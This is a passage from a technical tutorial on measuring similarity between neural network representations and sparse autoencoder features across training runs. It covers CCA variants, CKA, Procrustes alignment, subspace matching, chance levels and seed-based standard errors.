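| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ in both runs, so the first canonical correlation is 1. The second is 0. The first correlation would be 1 for any other numbers too, because zero-mean vectors with four entries lie in a three-dimensional space, where two planes through the origin always share a line.

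At least $p + q - (n-1)$ of the correlations equal 1 when that number is positive. For example, comparing two 768-dimensional layers on 1,000 tokens gives at least 537 perfect correlations. *A greedy approach to sparse canonical correlation analysis* (2008) also warns of this problem for data with fewer samples than total dimensions. Using more text doesn't solve the problem for rare features. If two 16-dimensional blocks fire on the same 30 tokens out of a million, at least two of their correlations are 1.

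*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that this problem affects every score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. Such a score gives the same result for any representation that has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and whose values on those inputs are linearly independent.

Even with more inputs than dimensions, CCA can find correlations between unrelated codes. *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) describes a 1980 result by Wachter on independent data. When the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of inputs, most of the measured correlations stay well above zero even though the true ones are all zero. For two independent 16-dimensional codes, Wachter's formula gives a largest correlation of about 0.6 with 160 inputs and about 0.2 with 1,600.

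Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that the weights $w$ and $v$ are unreliable in the same setting. The estimated combinations stay at an angle from the true ones, and this angle shrinks only as the number of samples per dimension grows. Matching individual directions in run A's block to those in run B's therefore requires many more inputs than dimensions.

### Dropping or down-weighting weak directions

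CCA gives every direction in a code equal weight, including those that contain only noise. Suppose each run's code has three uncorrelated coordinates with 50%, 49.5% and 0.5% of its variance. If the first two match perfectly and the third is unrelated noise, the correlations are 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.667.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes weak directions first. Raghu and colleagues take the principal components of each code, keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, and apply CCA to what remains. The score is the mean correlation,

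$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(p', q')}\sum_i \rho_i ,$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the numbers of components kept. In the example, this drops the third coordinate from both runs and raises the score to 1.

The cutoff makes the score depend on scale. Multiplying the third coordinate by 10 in both runs would keep it above the cutoff and bring the score back to 0.667. SVCCA is therefore unaffected by a linear map only if the map doesn't change which subspace survives the cutoff. The number of components kept also affects the bias from small samples. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that the numbers of components kept from the two datasets must add up to no more than the sample size, or perfect correlations appear automatically. In its simulations, keeping more than five components made the correlations too high, and keeping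 fewer made them too low.

Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the directions but gives less weight to the weak ones. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed it after finding that many canonical correlations continue to change long after a network's accuracy has levelled off. They took the unstable directions to be mostly noise, which would make a plain mean underestimate similarity. Their score is

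$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert ,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$ and $h_i = Xw_i$ is the $i$-th canonical combination, scaled to length one. In a synthetic test with known shared and unshared directions, this score barely changed as the share of noise directions grew, while the plain mean fell sharply and SVCCA fell less.

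Rotating the axes of run A's code can change the weights. Suppose its two columns are $2h_1 + h_2$ and $h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have canonical correlations of 1 and 0. Both weights are 2, so the score is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to 2.83 and 1.41 and raises the score to 0.667. The rotation doesn't change the information in the block, so projection-weighted CCA is a poor choice for blocks whose axes are arbitrary.

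Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products in $\alpha_i$, and also the correlations, turns the score into the $R^2$ of a linear regression:

$$R^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} .$$

This is the share of the variance in run A's code that run B's code can predict linearly. In the example, it is 0.667 both before and after the rotation. Like the one-sided scores for subspaces, it can change when the runs are swapped, because a wide code can predict a narrow one even when the narrow code cannot predict the wide one.

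### Testing whether a circle stays a circle

CCA treats a circle and a long ellipse as the same code, because an invertible linear map can turn one into the other. Two other measures are sensitive to the difference in shape.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two codes arrange the inputs relative to each other. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ when we treat each matrix as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues write it as

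$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F} .$$

Rotations don't change dot products, and the denominator cancels any overall scale.

Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings one code as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert XR - Y\rVert_F .$$

The solution comes from the SVD $X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which gives $R = UV^{\top}$. As *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains, the remaining distance depends on the overall scale of the codes, but the angle between them after the rotation does not. The cosine of that angle is

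$$\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Adding columns of zeros to the narrower code makes it possible to apply the formula to codes of different widths.

Suppose run A places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, and every day is equally common. The measures give these scores for three versions of run B:

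| Run B's code | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same circle, rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An ellipse three times as long as it is wide | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| A separate coordinate for each day | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the last row, run B has seven latents that each fire on a different day. The circle's two coordinates are weighted sums of those latents, so CCA cannot distinguish a circle from seven unrelated categories. CKA and Procrustes can, because the days are equally far apart in run B's code, while in run A's code Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

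Both scores are still 0.71 when the ellipse collapses into a line, so a score of 0.7 for a two-dimensional code is weak evidence of a shared circle. A plot of the two codes after the Procrustes rotation is more informative.

Codes can also look stretched just because of how a block scales its decoder directions. If a block doubles one decoder direction and halves the matching coordinate, its contribution to the reconstruction stays circular but its code becomes an ellipse. For blocks without orthonormal decoder directions, it is better to apply CKA and Procrustes to the vectors that the block adds to the reconstruction or, equivalently, to their coordinates in an orthonormal basis.

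The table below lists, for each measure, the changes that do not affect it. For the two one-sided measures, run A's code supplies the weights or the variance to be predicted.

| Measure | Ignored changes |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map of either code |
| SVCCA | Rotation and overall scale; other linear maps only if the same subspace survives the cutoff |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Any invertible linear map of run B's code; overall scale of run A's |
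| Linear regression $R^2$ | Any invertible linear map of run B's code; rotation and overall scale of run A's |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale |
| Procrustes cosine | Rotation and overall scale |

### What CKA gains and loses by using variance

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore stretching, because networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. They tested this on ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, they found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation.

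The gap was specific to those networks. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, and mean squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most. The test also compares whole layers, which contain many weak directions, while a block with three strong dimensions gives CCA much less noise to average over.

CKA has since become one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Its weakness is that it weights each direction by its variance in both codes. If 99% of each code's variance lies along a coordinate that the runs share, and the remaining 1% lies along unrelated coordinates, CKA is 0.9999. If the runs instead share only the weak coordinate, CKA is 0.0001, although the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 in both cases. Massive activations can therefore dominate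 CKA, as they do variance-weighted overlap, and the remedy is again to remove the dominant direction and recompute.

Small samples also inflate CKA, but less severely. Two independent 16-dimensional codes with equal variance in every direction score about 0.09 on 160 inputs. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, so independent codes score zero on average. Murphy and Brostow (2026) use this version to compare models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*.

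Procrustes has the advantage of returning the rotation $R$ itself, so a researcher can fit $R$ on half the inputs, apply it to the other half, and check whether each of run A's codes for Tuesday lands near run B's codes for Tuesday. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) also proves that, for suitably normalised codes, the Procrustes distance limits how much the outputs of linear decoders trained on the two codes can differ on average.

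### When to fit a rotation

Two SAEs trained on the same network already share a coordinate system, so a researcher can compare their subspaces directly or subtract one block's contribution from the other's on each input. Fitting a rotation would hide differences between the subspaces. In the duplicated weekday circle example, a Procrustes fit would give two perpendicular planes a perfect score.

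For separately trained networks, we can compare codes on the same text using CCA or CKA, neither of which needs a common coordinate system. Alternatively, we can fit a rotation between the two networks' activations and then compare subspaces as if they came from one network. This requires a single rotation for the whole layer, ideally fitted on text not used in the comparison. Fitting a new rotation for each pair of blocks would make the comparison uninformative, because some rotation always makes two subspaces of equal dimension coincide.

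*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists three requirements for the rotation method: equal widths, matching examples, and a relationship between the networks that is close to a rotation. It also mentions that Csiszárik and colleagues (2021) aligned the later layers of convolutional networks with different seeds as accurately with a rotation as with an unrestricted linear map.

### How far a rotation aligns two language models

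McCann tested the idea on SAEs, first with a transformer of about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. When McCann applied one network's SAE to networks trained from independent starting weights, it scored between −1.53 and −0.58. After a single rotation for each pair of networks at each site, it scored between 0.965 and 0.987. On the copies of Pythia-70m, the average scores at different sites were between −2.11 and 0.75 before rotation, and the rotation raised scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

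The fitted rotations look random, as the symmetry of the residual stream predicts. A uniformly random rotation in Pythia's 512 dimensions should differ from the identity matrix by about 32.00 (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and the fitted ones differed by 31.99 on average.

However, a high reconstruction score is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. McCann also gave the toy network's SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These vectors contain no features beyond their covariance, yet the SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. In the same set of networks, rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the highest-variance directions. The Pythia scores need the same comparison before they count as evidence about individual features.

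Firing patterns are a more direct test, and the Pythia results are less impressive there. McCann ran the same SAE on both networks' activations and correlated each latent's values across tokens. The mean correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the site, 15% to 51% of latents then had a correlation above 0.5. Small alignment errors can push a latent across its firing threshold, which may explain part of why the correlations are low. Even so, the data support a weaker conclusion than McCann's claim that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation.

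Another Pythia result conflicts with the rotation account. Without alignment, latents from SAEs trained on different copies had a mean best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If a random rotation separated the two networks, the best match among 4,096 directions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by proposing that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to write its reconstruction in its own network's coordinates, so it should be rotated as well. The high cosines may instead arise because the SAEs started from identical random weights and many latents barely moved during training. Comparing the trained directions with their starting values would test this.

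McCann also compared an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run. The SAE scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 across checkpoints, and 0.73 across checkpoints after a rotation, so a rotation accounted for most of the change. This is a single pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* calls it the most doubtful part of the work. According to the post, a large model pair would refute the rotation account if rotating did not improve reconstruction. The account can pass this test easily, since matching the high-variance directions alone should improve reconstruction.

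Murphy and Brostow provide stronger evidence for a different kind of direction. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations steered its output 92% as well as directions from the best unrestricted linear map. Because the test words were new, the fit can't have simply memorised the pairs. Their method also handles models of different widths by rotating only within the subspace that the two sets of directions share. These directions come from the models' outputs instead of a featurizer, so the result doesn't establish that SAE latents or blocks match equally well.

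### SVCCA on the dictionaries of different language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared whole SAE dictionaries from pairs of models, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested whether the latents have the same arrangement in both models, even if the individual directions differ.

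They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then put the decoder directions of paired latents in matching rows and applied SVCCA. Because the rows are latents instead of inputs, the score measures how well a linear map can carry one set of decoder directions onto the other. They also used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between latents in the two models. For a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and recomputed both scores.

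They found that correctly paired latents scored well above shuffled ones, especially in the middle layers, and that groups of latents for topics such as emotions were also similar. The shuffled baseline matters because, if SVCCA kept every dimension, a comparison with fewer than about 1,280 pairs (the sum of Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions and Pythia-160m's 768) could produce perfect correlations automatically. Shuffled pairs would be inflated in the same way.

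Lan and colleagues' result describes only latents that already had a plausible partner, and it doesn't show what share of a dictionary has one. They removed latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top five tokens, and dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. Removing the first group raised the scores substantially. McCann includes this study among those that rely on the cosine between decoder directions, but Lan and colleagues chose their two measures because each model learns its own basis and rotation doesn't affect either score.

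*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) returned to comparing inputs, measuring how much an input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between two models when using either the models' original vectors or SAE codes. The overlap was usually higher for SAE codes, particularly between image and text models, though it was sometimes lower between two image models. This suggests that SAEs preserve structure that models share, but neighbours can overlap even if no single latent or block has a counterpart in the other model.

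### Subspace match and its critic

CCA finds shared directions wherever they lie in the two subspaces. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, asked for something stricter, namely groups of whole neurons that span the same subspace. Let $z_v$ be the vector of neuron $v$'s values over the inputs. A set of neurons $S$ in one network and a set $T$ in another form an $\varepsilon$-approximate match if

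$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_s, \mathrm{span}(z_T)\big) \le \varepsilon\lVert z_s\rVert \ \text{ for every } s \in S,$$

and the same holds for every neuron in $T$ relative to the span of $S$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the two spans must be identical.

Combining two matches always gives another match, so every pair of layers has one largest match. The algorithm for finding it starts with all the neurons, removes any that lie too far from the other network's span, and repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain. Wang, Hu and colleagues also define simple matches, which don't break down into smaller matches. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean the networks had learned the same neurons.

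The researchers applied the method to image networks trained from different seeds and found very little similarity in most convolutional layers, with scores near zero in deep networks. Layers close to the input or output sometimes scored higher but contained few small matches. They left open whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace match was the wrong measure.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued that the measure was at fault. The paper gives an example of two small networks that supposedly produce identical outputs although their hidden layers have no match. Johnson added that the two hidden subspaces are isomorphic (an invertible linear map connects them), so we should consider the representations identical.

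The example is wrong as printed. On the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, both hidden neurons in the first network have the values $(1, 0)$, and the output is zero each time. In the second network, the hidden neurons have the values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the outputs are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so the two networks' outputs differ. Three of the four hidden neurons belong to an exact match. The hidden subspaces have one and two dimensions, so they aren't isomorphic either.

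The appeal to isomorphism would fail even with a correct example, because any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic, including a line that represents French text and one that represents percent signs. CCA also allows invertible linear maps, but its result is informative because it requires the mapped codes to agree on the same inputs.

A better example supports Johnson's first point. Suppose each input contains three positive numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, that vary independently. Network A's hidden neurons compute $u+v$ and $v$, network B's compute $u+w$ and $w$, and both networks subtract the second neuron from the first to output $u$. The outputs are identical, but no hidden neuron lies in the span of the other network's hidden neurons, so the exact subspace match is empty. CCA, by contrast, gives a correlation of 1 for $u$, which the networks share, and a second correlation of about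 0 with enough inputs, because they share nothing else.

As this example shows, the main weakness of subspace match is that its score depends on the neuron axes. Two layers can share a large subspace and still score zero if every neuron mixes shared and unshared directions. The near-zero scores therefore show that the networks have few groups of neurons with the same span, but they don't show that the networks have little in common. The layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues supports this reading, since they used linear CKA and found clear correspondences between convolutional networks with different seeds.

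## Pairing subspaces and setting the chance level

A featurizer can return thousands of blocks in no particular order, so comparing two runs starts with choosing which of run B's blocks to compare with each of run A's. The best of thousands of candidates will overlap a little with any block, even if the two runs have nothing in common, so the chance level has to account for the search for the best match.

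### The table of overlaps

Let $U_i$ be an orthonormal basis of run A's block $i$, with $p_i$ dimensions, and let $V_j$ be a basis of run B's block $j$, with $q_j$ dimensions. The table of projection overlaps has the entries

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\lVert U_i^{\top}V_j\rVert_F^2}{\min(p_i, q_j)} .$$

We can compute the overlap between every pair of subspaces from one matrix product. With all of run A's bases side by side in one matrix and all of run B's in another, the transpose of the first times the second contains one $p_i \times q_j$ block per pair, and the sum of the squared entries in that block is the pair's overlap.

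The simplest way to choose pairs is best match, which takes the highest entry in each row. One-to-one assignment instead uses each block only once and maximizes the total overlap, which the Hungarian algorithm does exactly. Suppose two blocks from each run have these overlaps:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.20.

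In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared the two rules on neurons. They trained four copies of an image network from different starting weights and matched neurons by the correlation between their activations. For most neurons, especially those with a close counterpart, both rules gave the same partner. Where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much weaker match. They suggested that one network might use six neurons to span a subspace of faces where another uses five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

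They therefore used different methods for one-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many matches. For one-to-many matches, they predicted each neuron from as few neurons in the other network as possible. These predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. For many-to-many matches, they clustered the neurons of both networks together.

With SAE latents, the choice between best match and one-to-one assignment has mattered little so far. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the latents matched under both rules made up 97.8% of those matched under either. Delisle and Tan found that one-to-one matching changed the share of important latents with a match by less than 0.3 percentage points. Both studies required a cosine of at least 0.7, which removes most of the bad pairs that a one-to-one rule forces. Best match also takes much less compute. *Stable and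 Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching picks the same partner with encoder weights as with decoder weights and both cosines are above 0.7.

Blocks are harder to match because they can split and merge. Suppose run A has one four-dimensional block and run B covers the same subspace with two planes. One-to-one assignment can pair the block with only one of the planes, and so can finding the best match in run B for each block in run A. Finding the best match in run A for each block in run B pairs both planes with the four-dimensional block. So it helps to search in both directions, pool all the blocks matched to the same partner, and compare that partner with their combined span. The combined span has more dimensions than each block alone, so its chance level is higher.

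### Sharing one block among several

Optimal transport handles splits and merges directly. It gives each block in run A a weight $a_i$ and each block in run B a weight $b_j$, with both sets of weights adding up to 1. It then finds the cheapest way to move the first set of weights onto the second:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} (1 - S_{ij})\,P_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j .$$

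The entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight that block $i$ sends to block $j$. A simple choice is to weight each block in proportion to its number of dimensions. If run A has blocks of four and two dimensions and run B has three planes, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 in run A and 1/3 each in run B. The four-dimensional block can then send half its weight to each of the two planes inside it.

Optimal transport has no advantage over the Hungarian algorithm when both runs have the same number of blocks and every block has the same weight, because some one-to-one assignment is then always an optimal transport plan.

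Suvorikova and colleagues apply transport to single latents, weighted by activation energy. They prove that when several latents in run B divide up the inputs on which one latent in run A fires, each receives its share of that latent's weight. They also model absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, run B's "music" latent might stay off for texts about jazz because its "jazz" latent represents both concepts. The plan then sends the absorbed share of run A's "music" latent to run B's "jazz" latent. Both results treat the latents involved in isolation, whereas in a full dictionary the plan must divide the same weight among all latents.

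They also add an entropy penalty, which makes the plan unique and easier to compute but spreads a little weight over every pair. As a result, comparing an SAE with itself no longer gives a cost of zero. Correcting for this removed about 75% of the measured difference between two topics under the strongest penalty they tested, but changed little under weaker penalties.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport for a different step, to measure the distance between the contexts where one latent fires most strongly and those where another does. It then matches each latent with its nearest neighbor, which is still a best-match rule, so several latents can have the same partner.

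### The overlap of random subspaces

Suppose run A's subspace has $p$ dimensions and run B's is a uniformly random subspace of $q$ dimensions. The average of the projector $P_B$ over all such subspaces can't favor any direction, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Since $P_B$ always has trace $q$, that average is $(q/d)I$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B) = \frac{q}{d}\operatorname{tr}(P_A) = \frac{pq}{d} .$$

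Dividing by the smaller dimension gives the expected projection overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{pq}{d\,\min(p,q)} = \frac{\max(p,q)}{d} .$$

In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, two random three-dimensional subspaces have an expected overlap of 3/768, or 0.004. For two 455-dimensional subspaces, it is 455/768, or 0.592. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore far above chance for the small subspaces but barely above it for the large ones. The larger size is realistic, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely reappear have an effective rank of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

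Large subspaces overlap partly because the space containing them has too few dimensions to keep them separate. In a 768-dimensional space, two 455-dimensional subspaces must share at least $455 + 455 - 768 = 142$ dimensions, so their overlap is at least $142/455 \approx 0.31$.

A significance test alone would miss the problem. The overlap of random 455-dimensional subspaces has a standard deviation of only 0.0008, so 0.6 is about ten standard deviations above chance. A rescaled score is more informative:

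$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} .$$

The corrected overlap is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A raw overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.60 for the three-dimensional subspaces and 0.02 for the 455-dimensional ones.

The formula also implies that best match will tend to choose wider blocks, because they overlap more by chance. For a three-dimensional block, a random 50-dimensional candidate has an expected overlap of 0.065, compared with 0.004 for a random three-dimensional one. Rescaling every entry of the table before choosing pairs reduces this bias.

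### Taking the best of thousands

The formula gives the expected overlap for one pair of subspaces chosen in advance, but a matching rule selects the candidate with the highest overlap. With 5,000 random three-dimensional candidates in 768 dimensions, the highest overlap averages about 0.014, almost four times the expected overlap for a single pair.

The effect is larger for cosines because they aren't squared. The cosine of two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 at $d = 768$. The highest cosine among 16,384 random candidates averages about 0.14. This average is well below the usual threshold of 0.7, but it rises as $d$ falls.

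Simulation gives the chance level for any matching rule and any mix of dimensions:

1. Replace each of run B's blocks with a random subspace of the same dimension. To draw one, fill a $d \times q$ matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and compute an orthonormal basis of its columns.
2. Build the table of overlaps, then apply the same matching rule and compute the same summary score as for the real runs.
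3. Repeat this a few hundred times. The average is the chance level, and the spread shows how much the score varies by chance.

*PhysSAE* (2026) follows this approach for single directions, putting two random Gaussian dictionaries through the same Hungarian matching as the real ones. The simulation can also give a cutoff for each block, such as the 99th percentile of its best overlap with random candidates. About 50 of 5,000 unrelated blocks would still pass that cutoff, so it's important to compare the number that pass with the number expected by chance.

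*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) derives a formula for the chance level of best-match cosines that agrees with simulations to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best cosine between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. That is only 2.44 times chance, so the chance level in this 128-dimensional model was about 0.30. In the larger Pythia-410M, the average best cosine reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

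These ratios are hard to compare across models because a cosine can't exceed 1. When chance is 0.30, even perfect agreement is only 3.3 times chance. On the rescaled measure, the arithmetic model's 0.73 becomes about 0.61, which is substantial agreement.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) reports each stability score with a chance level computed for that score. In SAEs trained on stored activations with a limited compute budget, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement in activations and in function improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction together with decoder matching relative to chance, agreement between activations on held-out data, and a check against known features or downstream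 effects.

### Choosing a null model

A null model generates comparisons with no real agreement. Random directions are the easiest choice, but they differ from trained features in many ways. Finding more agreement between runs than between random directions shows only that the agreement exceeds what the subspaces' dimensions and the search for pairs would produce. Other null models keep more of the structure of the real runs.

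| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number and dimensions of the blocks | The overlap comes from dimension and search alone |
| Directions with a measured covariance | Also which directions are strong or weak | Both runs merely favor the same few strong directions |
| Shuffled groupings | The latents and the cluster sizes | Any grouping of these latents would match as well |
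| Featurizers trained on an untrained network | The architecture, text and training procedure | The agreement doesn't depend on what the network learned |

Suppose we draw directions from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$. The typical squared cosine between two of them is roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2} ,$$

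which is one divided by the participation ratio. If the participation ratio is 50, the typical squared cosine is about 0.02, while for uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions it is 0.0013.

The activations' covariance can be a poor choice for $\Sigma$. When massive activations put nearly all of a layer's variance along one direction, almost every direction drawn with that covariance is nearly parallel to that dominant direction. But in the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, about 99% of trained SAE latents had a squared cosine below 0.03 with it. Real dictionaries would therefore score far below this null model, even if they agreed well with each other.

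Uniformly random directions have the opposite problem for the few latents that align with the dominant direction. If two latents each have a squared cosine of 0.3 with that direction, and the cosines have the same sign, that component alone contributes 0.3 to the cosine between the latents. Removing the dominant direction first avoids both problems. Using the covariance of the decoder directions is a stricter alternative, because it takes as given any region that both dictionaries favor and tests only whether the blocks within that region agree.

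Shuffled groupings are useful when the blocks are clusters of SAE latents. This control randomly reassigns run B's latents to clusters of the same sizes and repeats the comparison. If the score barely changes, the clustering contributed little. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses a related control for a model that predicts patient mortality. It holds the dictionary fixed, retrains the component that selects latents for each patient, and compares the selections with random subsets of the same dictionary. The selections were much more consistent than the random subsets.

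None of these three null models can detect agreement that comes from training itself. For example, Liu found that restarting inactive latents raised the average best cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the average later fell below that of an SAE trained without restarts. The early score was far above chance for random directions, but Liu attributes it to training dynamics rather than learned structure. Training featurizers on a randomly initialized network, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2, can expose some of these effects because the whole procedure stays the same.

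Another option is to train an SAE on the real network but freeze its decoder at random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random parts came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 for frozen against 0.90 for trained), predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). The decoder directions of two such SAEs with different seeds match only at chance level. Their codes could still agree, so the pair makes a good null model for CCA and for comparing firing patterns. The results mean that a plausible description of a latent is weak evidence that the same latent would appear in another run.

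### Seed pairs are not independent

Five seeds give 10 pairs of runs and 20 seeds give 190, but each run takes part in many pairs. An unusual run affects all of its pairs at once. Suppose the score for runs $s$ and $t$ is

$$m_{st} = \mu + u_s + u_t + e_{st} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $u_s$ is the effect of run $s$, and $e_{st}$ is noise specific to the pair. With $S$ runs, the average over all pairs has variance

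$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{S} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{S(S-1)} .$$

The first term shrinks with the number of runs, not the number of pairs. If it dominates, treating the pairs as independent understates the standard error by a factor of about $\sqrt{S-1}$, which is 2 for five seeds and 4.4 for 20.

A delete-one-seed jackknife avoids this mistake. It leaves out one run together with all its pairs, recomputes the average, and repeats this for every run. If $m_{(s)}$ is the average without run $s$ and $\bar m$ is the mean of these averages, the standard error is

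$$\mathrm{SE} = \Big(\frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(m_{(s)} - \bar m\big)^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

Suvorikova and colleagues used this method to test whether SAEs for a small story-writing model disagree more on stories about family than on stories about animals. With five seeds, the estimated difference in transport cost was 0.026. The standard error was 0.0038 for the choice of seeds and 0.0018 for the choice of documents, so adding documents would not have removed most of the uncertainty. The 95% interval for seed variation ran from 0.016 to 0.037. With 20 seeds, the interval narrowed to 0.022 to 0.031, even though it also included document variation.

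### How many seeds to train

Going from three seeds to five considerably narrows the 95% interval for an average score. The interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side with three seeds, 2.8 with five and 2.1 with 20, and the standard error also shrinks with more seeds.

Claims about individual latents need many more runs. If we fix one run and look for a latent in $N$ others, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate of the latent's reappearance rate $r$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$. For a latent with a true rate of 0.5, this is 0.25 with four other runs and 0.05 with the 95 that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Concluding with 95% confidence that a latent's rate is below 5% requires at least 59 other runs, even if the latent appears in none of them.

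With fewer runs, labels such as "stable" and "unstable" are unreliable for individual latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mainly uses three seeds. It labels a latent stable if it has a match in both other runs and unstable if it has a match in neither, and excludes the rest. A latent with a true match rate of 0.5 has a 25% chance of getting each label. With five seeds, each chance falls to about 6%. Such labels can still reveal average differences between large groups of latents.

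### Thresholds and turnover

A cosine threshold can't be applied unchanged to projection overlap. For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine, so the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an overlap of 0.49. An overlap threshold of 0.7 would require a cosine of at least 0.84.

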